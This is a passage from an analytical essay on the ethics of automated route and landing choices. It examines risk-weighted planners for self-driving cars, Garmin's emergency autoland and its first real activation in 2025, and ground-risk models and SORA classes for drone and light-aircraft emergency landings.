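- **Responsibility, J_R:** each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for the danger. The planner subtracts this term, so it gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger.

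Geisslinger justifies combining the first three by showing what each would choose alone. In his examples, two people face different chances of harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Term used alone | What it chooses | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 and the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1 and the other is safe |
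| Worst-off | The two are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

Only the equality term's choice is absurd. The total-risk term simply minimises expected harm, and a defender of casualty minimisation would accept its choice.

The equality term can change the planner's decisions even at a very low weight. Suppose the car can take path A, which puts risks of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.01 on three road users, or path B, which puts 0.12, 0.14 and 0.10 on them. Using only the total-risk and equality terms:

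| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Total-risk term | 0.33 / 3 = 0.11 | 0.36 / 3 = 0.12 |
| Equality term | (0.28 + 0.01 + 0.29) / 3 ≈ 0.193 | (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.027 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.303 | 0.147 |

Path A has the lower average risk, but path B scores far better under equal weights. The paths tie when the equality weight is 6 per cent of the total-risk weight (0.01 ÷ 0.167), and B wins above that. In a hundred such cases, path B would lead to about 36 serious injuries and path A to 33. Many people would accept three more injuries to avoid putting nearly all the danger on one person, but the designer should know that the equality weight can lead to those extra injuries.

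A high equality weight can even make the planner endanger someone for no benefit. Suppose one path raises the safest road user's risk by a small amount x and changes nothing else. The average risk rises by x/n, but the equality term falls by 2x/n because the safest person's risk is now closer to everyone else's. If the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, the planner will prefer this path, although it is worse for one person and better for nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the terms equal weights in their simulations, so their planner had this flaw. Real manoeuvres seldom change only one person's risk, but a designer can remove the problem by keeping the equality weight below half the total-risk weight, at least while responsibility plays no part.

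Taking the average creates another problem in crowded places. Suppose overtaking puts a risk of 0.001 on a cyclist. If the car and the cyclist are the only road users, this adds 0.0005 to the average. If eight pedestrians are also standing safely nearby, it adds only 0.0001, so saving time counts for five times as much relative to the cyclist's safety, even though she is in just as much danger. The maximum acceptable risk still protects her because the planner doesn't average it over bystanders, but below that limit her safety counts for less when more people are nearby.

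### Responsibility and the person on the pavement

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility for three reasons. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area each road user could reach while obeying the law, and a collision outside that area counts as at least partly their responsibility. Drivers also get a small share whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger onto the road than cyclists and pedestrians. Finally, a road user who had more room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, gets a larger share.

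Suppose that, in the example of paths A and B, the second road user, who faces the risk of 0.30, is half responsible (r = 0.5). After the deduction, the total-risk figures are 0.06 for A and about 0.097 for B. The planner now chooses B only if the equality weight exceeds 22 per cent of the total-risk weight.

The designers keep r below 1 so that increasing a responsible person's risk is never a goal in itself. This stops the total-risk term from favouring such an increase, but the equality term can still favour it. With the weights in Geisslinger's thesis (0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality), the planner would not increase a blameless person's risk just to make risks more equal. It could do this to someone whose r is above about 0.55 if that person had the lowest risk.

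The automated car can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Geisslinger gives the example of a driver who reacts to a vehicle outside the automated car's sensor range. That driver may be responding correctly, but the automated car detects only the manoeuvre, not the reason for it.

The responsibility term does not work as a constraint on harm either. In the pavement case, five people are in the road and one is on the pavement. If every hit is fatal and the car's occupants are left out, the total-risk term is 5/6 for staying in lane and 1/6 for swerving. The equality and worst-off terms are the same either way, so the planner swerves. If the five ran into the road recklessly, their deaths count for less, but the planner still swerves unless r is above 0.8, the value at which five reckless people weigh as much as one blameless person. Kauppinen's driver must not hit the man on the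 footpath to save three reckless students, but this planner would do so until their r reached two thirds.

Geisslinger's simulator treats the edge of the road as an obstacle, which keeps the car on the road as long as it has a collision-free path. When every path involves a collision, this no longer protects people on the pavement. To protect them, a manufacturer would have to add a separate rule, or a validity level below "collision" for paths that hit them.

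### Does a full bus count as one road user?

The planner gives each vehicle a single harm value, regardless of how many people are in it. Suppose one path puts a 0.01 risk of serious injury on each of the forty people in a bus, and another puts a 0.05 risk on a cyclist. The planner compares 0.01 with 0.05 and chooses the bus path, even though the expected number of serious injuries is 0.4 on that path and 0.05 on the cyclist's.

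The bus's mass makes this worse. In the harm model, a heavy vehicle's speed changes only slightly in a collision, so everyone inside seems well protected, but bus passengers are often standing or not wearing seat belts.

A designer could assume a typical number of passengers for each type of vehicle, or have buses transmit the number. Neither would break the bans on ranking people by personal characteristics, but counting passengers separately would leave the cyclist with little protection from the equality term. When the bus counts as one person, the equality term is simply the difference between its risk and the cyclist's. With forty passengers and one cyclist, there are 820 pairs of people, and only 40 of them include the cyclist, so the same difference in risk counts for about a twentieth as much. Using passenger numbers only in the total-risk term would avoid this.

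### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from several countries. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which leaves risk out of its cost function. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner's own vehicle faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks.

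The test does not include responsibility because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. The part of the planner most closely related to the moral arguments about who created the danger is therefore untested.

In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from an online survey and tested three of the terms separately. The table gives the total harm from simulated collisions, where one unit is roughly one expected serious injury. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

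| Planner | Own vehicle | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined terms | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Taking risk into account at all made by far the biggest difference, since even the selfish planner roughly halved total harm. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger describes this as moving harm from them to the automated vehicle, but people in other vehicles took on about twice as much of it as the automated vehicle did (1.07 against 0.51).

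The case for combining the terms is weaker, because the planner that only minimised total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the combined planner and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists. The worst-off term, used alone, did badly for the people it might seem designed to protect, probably because it leaves out how likely a collision is.

Limiting risk helped more than combining the terms did. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. He suggests that harm rose because a cautious car can cause crashes in a simulation where nobody brakes for it.

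These totals come from few collisions, so small differences between planners may be due to chance. The scenarios were also unusually hard, and researchers had built many of them to be dangerous. The winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36 to 50 per cent of the scenarios. Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners usually chose nearly the same path and that the differences showed up only over many scenarios, so they would be hard to notice from the roadside.

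Geisslinger's thesis includes no test in a real vehicle. In a press release on Presseportal, the university said it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. The prototype would have to run much faster first. It takes about 2.7 milliseconds per path on a single laptop processor core, or 270 milliseconds for a hundred paths, but a planner that updates ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds per update. Geisslinger expects processing paths in parallel to make it much faster.

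### Kirchmair and Paulo's objection

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, who devised the case of the small occupied vehicle used as a barrier, objected in 2023 that the planner's ethical principles are taken out of context and can conflict with each other.

The worst-off term comes from John Rawls, who was asking how the basic institutions of a society should treat its least advantaged members over their lives. Someone can accept Rawls's answer without thinking that a car should avoid the worst possible injury regardless of the more likely injuries this would cause. The responsibility term has a similar problem. In moral arguments, responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have done, while the planner checks whether someone is outside the area they could lawfully reach. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running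 for his life.

The planner's developers acknowledge that its principles conflict and combined them for that reason. In European Scientist's *Safer algorithm for self drive cars*, Poszler says that traditional theories led to a dead end because many traffic situations leave no option that respects every principle. A weighted sum sets how much of one principle the car will give up for another, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because someone still has to justify the weights.

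Geisslinger's thesis offers a more modest defence that could serve as a reply. He writes that philosophers want consistent theories while engineers want to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. That is fair, and the planner does improve on the standard and selfish ones in simulation. But this defence doesn't justify the equality and worst-off terms, because a planner without them did about as well.

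### Claims that differ by road user

Ethical Valence Theory avoids adding people's risks together. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the idea that every road user has a claim on the car not to harm them. The worse someone's injury would be, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, which is a rank that depends on what kind of road user they are. A moral profile then tells the car how to combine claims with valences. Two examples are:

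- **Risk-averse altruist:** the car protects the person with the highest valence, unless this puts its passenger at severe risk.
- **Threshold egoist:** the car protects its passenger, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

The car uses these moral profiles only in a dilemma, when every available action would break at least one of three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other people, and to obey traffic law. Otherwise, ordinary driving software controls the car and follows all three. In a dilemma, avoiding harm to people takes priority over traffic law.

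Under the theory, a passenger may reasonably expect her own car to favour her to some degree, though she is not the only person who matters. The risk-averse altruist profile is also easier to explain to a buyer than a set of four weights. But its choices depend heavily on where "severe" begins. Evans and colleagues set the threshold for severe injury in a frontal crash at a change in speed of 7.78 m/s. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian, who has the highest valence, or a wall that would stop it completely. With that threshold, the altruist profile sends the car into the wall at 7.7 m/s but into the pedestrian at 7.9 m/s, even though the higher speed is more dangerous for her.

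Refusing to add claims together also has a drawback. In the pavement case, all six people have equally strong claims not to be killed. If they also have the same valence, five claims are no stronger than one, and the theory provides no reason for the car to spare the five. A designer who thinks numbers matter would have to add a tie-breaking rule, such as one based on Scanlon's argument that each extra person must make some difference.

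Letting manufacturers set valences is also risky. The theory would allow ranking people by age, income or profession, though Evans and colleagues note that legal and ethical rules may permit little more than distinguishing, say, cyclists from pedestrians. They also admit that the car's injury estimates are rough, and that avoiding one dilemma may lead directly to another that the car didn't predict.

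*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) takes a related approach to ordinary driving. It also gives different people's reasons adjustable weights, and it adds a balance term that penalises a path for leaving anyone out. An engineer runs it on top of an existing planner, which still steers the car, to see, for example, how an overtaking manoeuvre trades comfort and efficiency against traffic rules. This helps manufacturers find conflicts in their planners, but someone still has to decide what the car should do about them.

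### Learned policies with a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin argue that planners with hand-written formulas need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance. Their system learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in simulated traffic. Training rewards it for driving well and penalises it for putting people at risk. A neural network sets the sideways distance, target speed and duration of each manoeuvre, and conventional software turns these values into a smooth path.

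The training method looks for the policy π that gives the best result in:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ(D(π) − η) ]

J is the expected reward, D is the expected total risk cost and η is the limit on D. The number λ works like a weight on risk that training adjusts, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable level of risk instead of a weight, which is easier to explain to the public.

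Serious danger is rare in recorded traffic, so the system might learn little about it. Li and Okhrin therefore replay high-risk moments more often during training.

Li and Okhrin's limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can meet it and still be very dangerous on one of them. Suppose the limit is 0.001 per drive. A policy that scores 0 for risk on 999 drives and 1 on the thousandth meets it exactly, even if the thousandth drive ends with the car on an occupied pavement. Geisslinger's planner, by contrast, checks its limit on every path, ten times a second. Li and Okhrin's training objective does not make the finished policy respect the limit in each new situation, so a constraint that protects a particular person needs a separate check on the path before the car follows it.

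Their tests also made prediction easier than it would be on a road. The system predicted the movements of other vehicles with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists it used their recorded paths with some random noise added. A car on the road has to predict those paths, and pedestrians and cyclists suffer most if its predictions are wrong.

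## Choosing a landing place by fixed rules: pilots and emergency autoland

A pilot whose only engine has stopped has to pick one place to land, whereas a car's planner can compare dozens of paths ten times a second. US law leaves the choice of landing place almost entirely to the pilot. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the federal flight rules in the eCFR, gives the pilot "the final authority" on how the aircraft is operated. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

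Those rules do protect other people. Another eCFR section, *Careless or reckless operation*, forbids careless or reckless flying that endangers someone else's life or property. But a careful pilot can still run out of harmless options, and neither section explains how to choose between the people on board and the people below, or what Foot's pilot should do.

### What pilots learn about crash landings

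The emergency landing guidance in the *Airplane Flying Handbook*, a training manual from the US Federal Aviation Administration, is mainly about keeping the occupants alive. It teaches that a crash landing on almost any terrain is survivable if the pilot lets the wings, landing gear and belly break up and absorb the impact before the cabin does. A typical light aircraft protects its occupants up to a deceleration of nine times gravity. Stopping at that constant rate takes only about 9.4 feet from 50 mph and 37.6 feet from 100 mph.

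Some of this advice could endanger people on the ground. The handbook recommends using crops, brush and "even manmade structures" to slow the aircraft, which is acceptable if the structure is a fence but not if it is an occupied house. It also warns about power lines and roadside obstacles when landing on a road, but such a landing could also injure an oncoming driver.

The two interests usually coincide. According to the handbook, most pilots instinctively look for the largest flat, open field, and are right to do so. An open field is also where an aircraft is least likely to hit anybody.

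This makes it hard to tell afterwards whom a pilot was trying to protect. Tributes to pilots who die in crashes often say that they steered away from houses. If the wreck is in a field beside a village, this may be true, but a pilot who thought only of his own survival would have picked the same field. A pilot who had lost control or consciousness could also have missed the houses by luck. An investigator would need further evidence to confirm the tribute, such as a radio call or a turn away from a place that offered the occupants a better chance of survival.

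Trying to avoid a built-up area can also go wrong. The handbook accepts that a pilot whose engine fails just after take-off from a city airport might turn back because of the hazards ahead, but its example shows how much height this takes. The engine stops at 300 feet, and the pilot needs four seconds to react. At a standard rate of turn, pointing the aircraft back at the runway takes another 75 seconds. A glide at 1,000 feet per minute loses about 1,316 feet in those 79 seconds, so the aircraft would hit the ground long before finishing the turn. A steeper turn is quicker but risks a stall, after which the pilot can't choose what the aircraft hits. A controlled landing in a mediocre place straight ahead may therefore be safer for people on the ground too.

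### How emergency autoland picks an airport

Emergency autoland deals with a different failure, in which the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the idea came from a 1999 Learjet accident that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The jet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. It flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, and nobody on board could choose where it came down.

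Garmin, which makes flight-deck electronics, won the first certification for such a system in May 2020. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, describes how it works for EASA, the European aviation regulator:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button, or the system engages by itself after it detects an inactive pilot, an unsafe attitude or low cabin pressure.
2. The software lists suitable airports within 200 nautical miles, along with the destination in the flight plan. An airport needs a published satellite-navigation approach to qualify.
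3. It compares them by runway length and width, distance, fuel range, terrain, weather and other factors.
4. It plots a route that avoids known terrain, bad weather and prohibited airspace, and picks a new airport if rain at the first one gets too heavy.
5. It broadcasts a mayday call with the chosen runway and the expected time of landing.
6. It lands the aircraft, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

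If no suitable airport is in range, the aircraft flies straight and level, or climbs if terrain is in the way, while the software keeps searching. The system avoids Class B airports, the busiest category in the United States, and normally picks a smaller one nearby. Controllers can hear its messages, but it cannot act on their instructions. A pilot who recovers can switch it off at any time.

Garmin's patent *Emergency autoland system* (Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for comparing runways, though the certified software may work differently. Each feature of a runway gets a merit M between −1 and 1, which is negative if the feature is outside acceptable limits. The software multiplies each merit by a weight K and adds the results. If any merit is negative, it then subtracts a penalty equal to the sum of all the weights.

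Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a storm is sitting over the longer and closer of two runways:

| | Weight | Runway A | Runway B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway length | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weather | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Travel time | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Penalty | | 0 | −6 |
| Total | | 2.4 | −2.2 |

Without the penalty, runway B would score highest. With it, any runway that breaks a limit scores below zero and all others score zero or more, so the software picks B only if every other runway also breaks a limit. In this respect, the limits work like the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner. The patent also specifies what the software does when no option meets the limits. If every route passes through bad weather, it allows progressively worse weather until it finds a route. If no airport is within range on the remaining fuel, it selects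 the one the aircraft could reach soonest and ignores all other factors.

A Garmin engineer told Twin & Turbine, in *Garmin Autoland*, that each aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights, because some aircraft need longer runways or cope better with bad weather. Piper, for instance, wanted at least 5,000 feet of runway for its M600 but would accept 4,500 if there was no other choice. Garmin's test pilots reviewed the airports that the software picked until they agreed with its choices. The fixed rules are therefore based on what experienced pilots would do, and they leave out anything those pilots did not consider.

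### Does it take account of people below?

Population doesn't appear in EASA's list of factors, in Garmin's own list (weather, fuel, runway surface and length, terrain, obstacles "and more") or in the patent's much longer one. The patent's list includes buildings only as obstacles for the aircraft to clear. Because these lists are open-ended, the certified software could still take population into account, but nothing in them suggests that it counts the people along the route.

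The system avoids Class B airports because their airspace is congested, according to Twin & Turbine. This doesn't necessarily protect large cities, since the smaller airport that the system picks instead may be surrounded by suburbs. The patent suggests using its route calculations in other situations to keep aircraft away from noise-sensitive and wildlife areas. With a map of where people live, the same calculations could presumably keep aircraft away from populated areas.

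The more immediate danger is to people at the airport. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* warns that the system does not check notices of closed runways, detect other aircraft, or take account of people and equipment on the runway. It may also land against the direction of other traffic. According to The Air Current, it can't break off an approach and climb away to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. If the system selects a closed runway where a maintenance crew is working, the aircraft will land there.

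Protecting workers on a closed runway is up to the controllers. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, states that the software doesn't consider closed runways and that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered. Controllers can't redirect the aircraft, so they have to get everyone else out of its way. The system helps by waiting 25 seconds after its first call so that they can clear conflicting traffic, and by choosing airports with a control tower where possible. At an airport without a tower, the workers are safe only if somebody hears the broadcasts and acts on them.

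A hard rule against landing on a closed runway would protect the maintenance crew, but the software would need reliable, current closure notices and an exception for an aircraft that can't reach any other runway. That exception brings back the pilot's dilemma of whether to endanger the maintenance crew for the sake of the passengers.

### The first real use

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had added autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and autoland engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

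On the way, the system repeatedly broadcast the words "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* that they chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and the system was all-or-nothing. The company added that they were ready to take over if anything went wrong, and cited their legal authority in an emergency.

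One of the pilots got through on the emergency frequency to report the loss of pressure, but the crew couldn't switch to another frequency without cancelling autoland. The tower controller, who thought the King Air had no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and told other pilots to wait, which the software couldn't do. The airport closed until the runway was clear.

The official statements quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* include neither a cause for the pressure loss nor a judgment of the crew. The FAA confirmed the landing, said that the pilot had lost contact with controllers, and announced an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, was still deciding whether to open one. The explanation of the pilots' decision comes from their employer.

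Their decision matters because the system was certified on the assumption that nobody could fly the aircraft. The Air Current reports that this assumption let Garmin meet a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. Suppose, using invented figures, that autoland lands safely 98 times in 100 and a healthy crew 999 times in 1,000. If the only pilot is unconscious, autoland saves nearly everyone who would otherwise die. If a healthy crew is available, leaving it on makes a crash twenty times as likely, which endangers people on the ground as well as those on board. The King Air's crew may have been right that ice, mountains and an unexplained failure had made their own odds much worse than that, but the system's certification isn't evidence that they were.

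The flight manual supplement for the King Air restricts autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. It left out the fact that the system can't go around, which a supervising pilot would want to know. In The Air Current's view, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had failed. That would have been only partly fair, because they could have disconnected the system at any moment but lacked some of the information they needed to decide when.

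### When fixed rules are enough

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and that the King Air's landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence, because a system that failed half the time would still pass a single test half the time. Garmin's trials are better evidence. The company had made 800 flights in the M600 alone by the spring of 2019, and it tested the brakes on a runway that it had asked the airport not to plough after a snowstorm.

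Fixed rules make such testing more useful. The same aircraft, position, weather and fuel should lead to the same choice of runway, so an inspector can repeat a case and check the result against a written rule. The rules also let the designer avoid most of the moral problem. An aircraft with an unconscious pilot endangers its passengers and everyone beneath it until it lands, and landing it on a runway removes both dangers. As long as the runway is clear and the aircraft can reach it safely, the software seldom has to trade one group's safety for another's.

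That condition fails in the pilot's case. Franklin warns that autoland may not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, is out of fuel, or has controls that can't move freely. Autoland also needs working Garmin electronics, and if it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. These are the failures most likely to put every runway out of reach. The pilot then has to choose among fields, roads and rooftops, and a system limited to airports has no landing sites to compare.

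The patent mentions fields and lakes as possible destinations, and it describes a version that would plan a glide to a runway after an engine failure. But adding fields to the list would not be enough, because a formula that scores sites on length, width and flatness could give a high score to a crowded beach. The software would also need an estimate of who is on the ground and a rule for weighing their safety against that of the people on board.

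## Choosing a landing place by weighing the people below

Software that lands an aircraft away from an airport has to estimate who is underneath. Much of the research on this concerns drones, which pose a simpler moral problem. Nobody is on board, so the software can try to minimise deaths on the ground without weighing them against passengers' lives.

### How engineers calculate ground risk

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning*, multiply four numbers to get the expected deaths per flight hour:

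D = P × A × σ × F

- **P** is the probability that the drone fails and falls during an hour of flight.
- **A** is the area it strikes.
- **σ** is the number of people per unit of area.
- **F** is the probability that a person it hits will die.

F depends on how hard the drone hits and how much shelter people have:

F = 1 / (1 + √(α/β) × (β/E)^(1/(4s)))

E is the drone's energy on impact, in joules. The shelter factor s runs from just above 0 for people in the open to 1 for the best protection that buildings or trees can give. Pang and colleagues set α at 1,000,000 joules, the energy that kills half the people hit when s is 0.5. They set β at 100 joules, the threshold for killing someone with almost no shelter. (The square root has to cover only α/β for α to have this meaning.)

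Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, describe a drone that would carry equipment such as defibrillators across a city. It weighs 7 kg, and if it fell from 120 metres, it would hit the ground at 48.5 m/s with about 8,200 joules. The formula then gives these probabilities of death for a person it hits:

| Shelter factor | Probability of death |
|---|---|
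| 0.1 (almost in the open) | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 (best protection) | 3% |

A drone can endanger fewer lives by coming down in a more populated area if the people there are sheltered, whereas Foot's pilot should steer towards the less inhabited area. Suppose the drone can come down either in a park with 500 people per square kilometre, all in the open, or on blocks of flats with 5,000 per square kilometre, all indoors with the best protection. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) treats the area struck as a circle whose diameter is the aircraft's length, which gives about 0.8 square metres for a one-metre drone. The expected number of deaths is then about 0.0004 in the park and 0.0001 at the flats, which makes the park more than three times as dangerous.

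EASA bases its own estimate of the area on a fixed-wing drone crash, which covers more ground than other kinds of crash. A larger area would raise both figures by the same factor, so the park would still be the worse choice.

Nobody knows P very well. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) notes that researchers often rely on expert opinion, such as an assumed rate of one catastrophic accident per 100,000 flight hours. But P matters only for deciding whether to fly. Once the drone has failed, the choice of landing place depends on the other three numbers.

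Errors in σ are more serious in an emergency. Census maps record where people live, so they can show shops, offices and sports grounds as empty when they are crowded during the day, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Pang and colleagues correct for this by raising the estimated density near places that attract people. Their estimate is about 2.7 times the local average at the centre of such a place and falls to the average a kilometre away, but it does not vary with the time of day.

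### How drone approval uses ground risk

European regulators use similar quantities to decide whether a drone may fly at all. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) also keeps version 2.0 in force, but national authorities can be stricter. In Finland, new applicants have had to use version 2.5 since 31 March 2026 (Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*). The main change is that version 2.5 classifies ground risk by the number of people per square kilometre instead of by descriptions such as "populated environment".

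The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would be no more dangerous to outsiders than crewed aircraft. The ground-risk assessment has four main steps:

1. The applicant finds the most densely populated part of the area where the drone will fly or could fall.
2. The applicant looks up a ground risk class, using that density and the drone's size and top speed.
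3. The applicant subtracts points for measures that reduce the risk, such as a parachute.
4. The final class and the risk of hitting other aircraft together determine a level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.

The table gives the classes for three sizes of drone.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
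|---|---|---|---|
| Area closed to uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

One point represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk. A one-metre drone over a dense city centre starts in class 6, which means at least level V, so its maker needs a type certificate, much as for a crewed aircraft. If the operator gets one point off because most people below are indoors and another for a parachute, the final class is 4. The level then falls to III if the risk of hitting other aircraft is low, and the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies. An operator whose final class is above 7 can't use SORA and has to change the plan or seek full certification.

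This target is a constraint because it limits the risk to uninvolved people whatever the flight is for. A drone carrying a defibrillator must meet the same target as one filming a concert, even though someone could die if the first is grounded. The target doesn't cover people who take part in the operation, but they should give informed consent to the risk.

The target applies to each flight hour, so it doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If drones flew ten million hours a year over one city and only just met the target, they would kill about ten people every year. SORA also excludes aircraft that carry people, so it doesn't cover the pilot's choice between passengers and residents.

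### Why a busy road can be the worst place to land

A road is flat and open, and some designers have treated roads as good places for a drone to land. Guerin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They rank the possible results of a forced landing in a city on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Result | Severity |
|---|---|
| An accident involving moving vehicles | 5 (several deaths) |
| Hitting a person | 4 (one death) |
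| Starting a fire, or hitting a building or power line | 3 |
| Hitting a parked vehicle | 2 (slight injury or damage to the drone) |

A parachute reduces the severity of hitting a person from 4 to 2, but it helps much less on a road, because the drone still comes down in front of moving cars. An emergency plan for clearing the area doesn't help, since the accident would happen almost immediately.

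The basic formula for ground risk leaves out this danger because it counts only the people the drone hits. Pang and colleagues add a second calculation for roads, in which σ is the density of vehicles and F is the average death rate in vehicle accidents. Their calculation still omits crashes in which a driver swerves to avoid the drone and hits someone else.

Guerin and colleagues propose that an emergency landing system should "avoid roads at all costs", leave a margin for a parachute drifting in the wind, and avoid landing in populated areas unless it can soften the impact. The rule about roads is too strict, because it would make a drone with a good parachute land in a crowded square rather than on an empty road. Banning only roads with traffic would avoid this, but the drone would have to detect the traffic.

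In *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation*, Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to label every pixel in an aerial image as grass, roof, person, car and so on. The software then gives each label a risk level, with grass the lowest. These levels combine danger to people with damage to property and to the drone, so a designer who puts human life first would have to separate the danger to people from the other risks.

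The training images come from heights of 5 to 30 metres. At that height, the software can detect who is there, but a failing drone can reach few landing places. A population map covers the whole city but can't show that a school has just let out. A designer could use the map to pick a district and the camera to pick a spot within it.

Guerin and colleagues wanted regulators to give applicants credit for such systems, which SORA 2.0 did not do. Version 2.5 gives one point for observing the ground during flight. Its list of credits has no separate entry for automatic emergency landing, but authorities may accept measures that are not on the list.

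### Choosing an airport for a Cessna without an engine

Larger aircraft need more room to land than a patch of grass provides. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner for a four-seat Cessna 182 whose engine has stopped near Washington, D.C. The planner ranks six airports, then searches for a gliding path to the best one. It assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one of the six.

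Each airport gets a weighted sum of five scores:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Height available for the distance | 0.5 |
| No commercial flights | 0.15 |
| Not a military airfield | 0.15 |
| Headwind on landing | 0.1 |
| Runway length and width | 0.05 |

Height gets the largest weight because an aircraft with height to spare can fly around danger on the way. A commercial airport loses 0.15, so its height score must be more than 0.3 better to beat an otherwise equal small airfield (0.15 divided by the height weight of 0.5). In 1,000 simulated emergencies, the planner chose College Park, a small civilian airfield, 314 times and Ronald Reagan Washington National, a busy commercial airport, 278 times. Tekaslan and Atkins explain that Reagan is often within reach because it is in the middle of the map.

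None of the five scores measures how many people live around the airport or on the way to it, so population can affect the route but not which airport the planner tries first. If the best-scoring airport lies behind a dense suburb and the second-best behind farmland, the planner turns to the second only if its search for a route to the first fails.

### Scoring the people and aircraft along the way

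The planner builds the path in short segments and gives every possible next position a penalty. One part of this penalty is the time the aircraft has spent in or near busy or restricted airspace since the emergency began. Half of the traffic score comes from the recorded positions of aircraft around Reagan on one day in January 2025, a quarter from helicopter routes, and a quarter from no-fly zones.

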